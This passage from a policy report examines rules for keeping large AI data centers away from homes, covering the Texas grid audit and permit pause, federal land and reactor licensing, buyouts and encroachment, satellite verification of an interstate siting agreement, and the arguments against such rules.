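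On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of the state. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centers. The audit asked about each project's setbacks, among many other things, but the directive set no minimum distance.

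The order did not ban construction. Bavto (2026), in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*, notes that it did not automatically affect existing data centers or projects outside ERCOT's grid. In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*. This made it harder for companies to avoid the wait by building their own power plants, because gas turbines usually need an air permit.

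Enforcement was uneven even then. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two advocacy groups found the state's environmental agency still clearing some construction permits for data centers. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. A distance rule would also be enforced unevenly if a computer approved applications without anybody looking at a map.

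The pause on environmental permits ended in November, after ERCOT had collected answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects but before it published its findings. The state soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed protections (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). One policy analyst told Texas Public Radio that extending the pause is largely within a governor's power (*Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). But giving communities more say over sites will probably take legislation, and Republicans still control the state senate.

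A majority of senators have signed on to a bill on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. These are the subjects voters have complained about, and they do not include distance from homes.

A grid regulator could require proof of a buffer before connecting a site, and developers would find this hard to ignore because data centers need power. But a regulator created to keep electricity reliable and affordable might need new legal authority to refuse a connection over blast distances. An executive order can quickly impose a pause, as in Texas, but the next governor can cancel it, and the buffer has to last as long as the building.

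### Federal land, contracts and reactor licenses

Presidents Biden and Trump have both issued orders to speed up data center construction. An order by Biden made federal land available for AI data centers. Trump's later orders streamline permits and environmental reviews but don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation.

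As a landlord, the federal government can write any separation distance into a lease. It can also keep the surrounding federal land empty for as long as it chooses, which a county cannot do with private land. The Special Compute Zones proposal from rebuilding.tech favors federal land partly because local control is limited there. It would place clusters of at least 5,000 megawatts in the zones and attach security conditions to government loans. The same loan agreements could include distance and population limits. However, these lease and loan conditions would bind only companies that lease federal land or take government loans.

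Military and intelligence contracts could also include siting rules, as they already do for private munitions plants. The Defense Department could require a buffer around any data center that runs its software. A cloud company could comply by putting its government work in one remote building and leaving its other sites where they are. If the military work is what makes a building a target, moving that work would be enough to keep the target away from populated areas.

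If a company builds a reactor on its own campus, the NRC's siting rules apply, including the requirement for an exclusion area. For a new reactor, that area may need to extend only a quarter of a mile (1,320 feet), compared with 2,250 feet under the draft rule. Because the exclusion area surrounds the reactor rather than the whole campus, data halls at the far end of a 400-acre square of buildings, about 4,200 feet on each side, could still be next to homes.

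A data center beside an existing nuclear plant doesn't need an NRC license of its own. Amazon was building one next to the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania in January 2025, according to Davidson.

### Existing sites and new houses

New rules usually exempt buildings that already have permission. New York's order does not apply to facilities that hold all their permits, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop already approved projects in Texas. A new siting rule would therefore not cover most of today's urban data centers.

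Regulators have a better chance of enforcing siting rules when an owner wants to expand, as at Abilene. A state could refuse to permit the new buildings unless they met the required distance or the owner moved fuel and batteries away from homes. It could also cap the amount of fuel and batteries at every site, old or new, as the military caps explosives. Owners could comply within weeks by removing some, but they would then have less backup power.

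Buying out the neighbors is possible but expensive. In a suburb with 5,000 people per square mile, about 2,850 people would live within 2,250 feet of a site, in about 1,140 homes. Buying those homes at a hypothetical $400,000 each would cost $456 million. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $50 billion campus but could exceed the value of an older, smaller data center, and some owners would refuse to sell.

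Setbacks partly prevent encroachment because they are usually on the data center's own land. If buildings must be 1,000 feet inside the site's boundary, nobody else can put a house in those 1,000 feet. Small sites need proportionally more land for this. With a 1,000-foot strip on every side, a 400-acre square of buildings needs about 875 acres, while a 20-acre square needs almost 200. A long setback therefore favors very large campuses, which may also be more tempting targets.

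The county that approves a data center also decides whether houses can be built on the land around it, and a setback restricts only the data center. In Henry County, a data center beside industrial land needs a setback of only 500 feet, so if the county later rezoned that land for housing, new homes could stand 500 feet from the building. To prevent this, the county could record a no-build zone on its planning map when it approves the data center, or require the company to buy easements on the surrounding land.

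### What satellites could check in an agreement between states

Two rival governments could agree to keep their largest AI data centers away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. This limit would be easier to check from space than most limits on AI. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show the ground in 10-meter squares, and a 2,250-foot buffer is about 69 squares wide. A new housing estate inside the buffer would be clearly visible, although detecting a single farmhouse might require a sharper commercial image.

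The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much satellite images can show about these sites. In images with a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can often pick out the main halls, cooling towers, substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators. Images taken during construction sometimes show where the rows of computers will stand.

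Images can show that a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs from early 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. The Memphis photographs were useful because people could compare them with a permit. A treaty would likewise need to set exact distances and capacities to compare with images.

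Capacity is harder to judge than location. Epoch AI estimates it by counting cooling equipment, and its estimate for xAI's Memphis site ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. If the same proportional error applied everywhere, a site with a true capacity between 60 and 150 megawatts could be estimated as either above or below a 100-megawatt threshold. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by exchanging electricity records or allowing inspectors to visit.

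Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a building, how many are running or whether they are training a model. Undeclared data centers are also hard to find by satellite, because small ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings and even big ones can look like warehouses. Thermal cameras may help, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, but heat doesn't reveal what a computer is calculating.

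An agreement between governments would probably begin with each one declaring its large data centers, and the others could check the list against satellite images. A rival could use the list to choose targets, but the largest sites are already hard to hide. The parties would also have to decide whether a site counts toward the country where it stands or the country whose company runs it, since an American company's data center in the Gulf, for example, is under local law.

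Each government would benefit most from its own compliance, because remote sites would protect its citizens if its rival attacked, and it could get that benefit without a treaty. The treaty would add a shared list of sites, which might make each side less likely to mistake an ordinary commercial project for a secret one.

A government might still break the agreement if it thought civilians around a data center would discourage an attack. Large data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a rival government would probably notice the violation during construction. But the rival could only protest, impose penalties or leave the agreement, whereas the NRC can stop a reactor before it runs.

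### The case against a siting rule

Opponents of new restrictions worry most about speed. According to rebuilding.tech, companies withdraw more than 70 per cent of the energy projects waiting to connect to the American grid because the wait is so long, and new transmission line construction has fallen from about 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500. A rule that sent data centers farther from existing lines would lengthen the queue. Rebuilding.tech's supporters also want the United States to keep its lead over China, where power generation has grown much faster over the last 25 years.

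A strict American rule could also push construction abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cheap energy, quick permits, subsidies and permissive siting rules among the attractions of other countries, especially the Gulf states. The project, which is funded by Google's charitable arm, also describes the dangers of building overseas. A rule written to protect Americans from a possible strike could move data centers to the Gulf, where drones have already hit three.

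These arguments are much stronger against a 20-mile density limit than against a buffer of less than half a mile, which would require little extra land on a large campus. A fixed distance might even save developers time, because they could check it before buying land. Today a project can fail at a late hearing. The Regulatory Review reports that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025.

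Still, a buffer would not end that opposition. Residents object mainly to electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, and a buffer would reduce only the noise and, to a lesser extent, the pollution. They would have reason to resist a federal law that offered them a buffer but took away their power to refuse the project. Such a law is conceivable because, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), some experts expect the federal government to try to override local bans, as it has in fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines.

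Opponents can also say that the danger is unproven. No data center in the United States has been bombed, and AP reported no casualties at the Gulf sites. The federal government could reasonably decide that the chance of a domestic attack is too small to justify any rule. But fuel and battery fires can happen without an attack, and counties can already use their ordinary zoning powers to require enough distance to protect against them.
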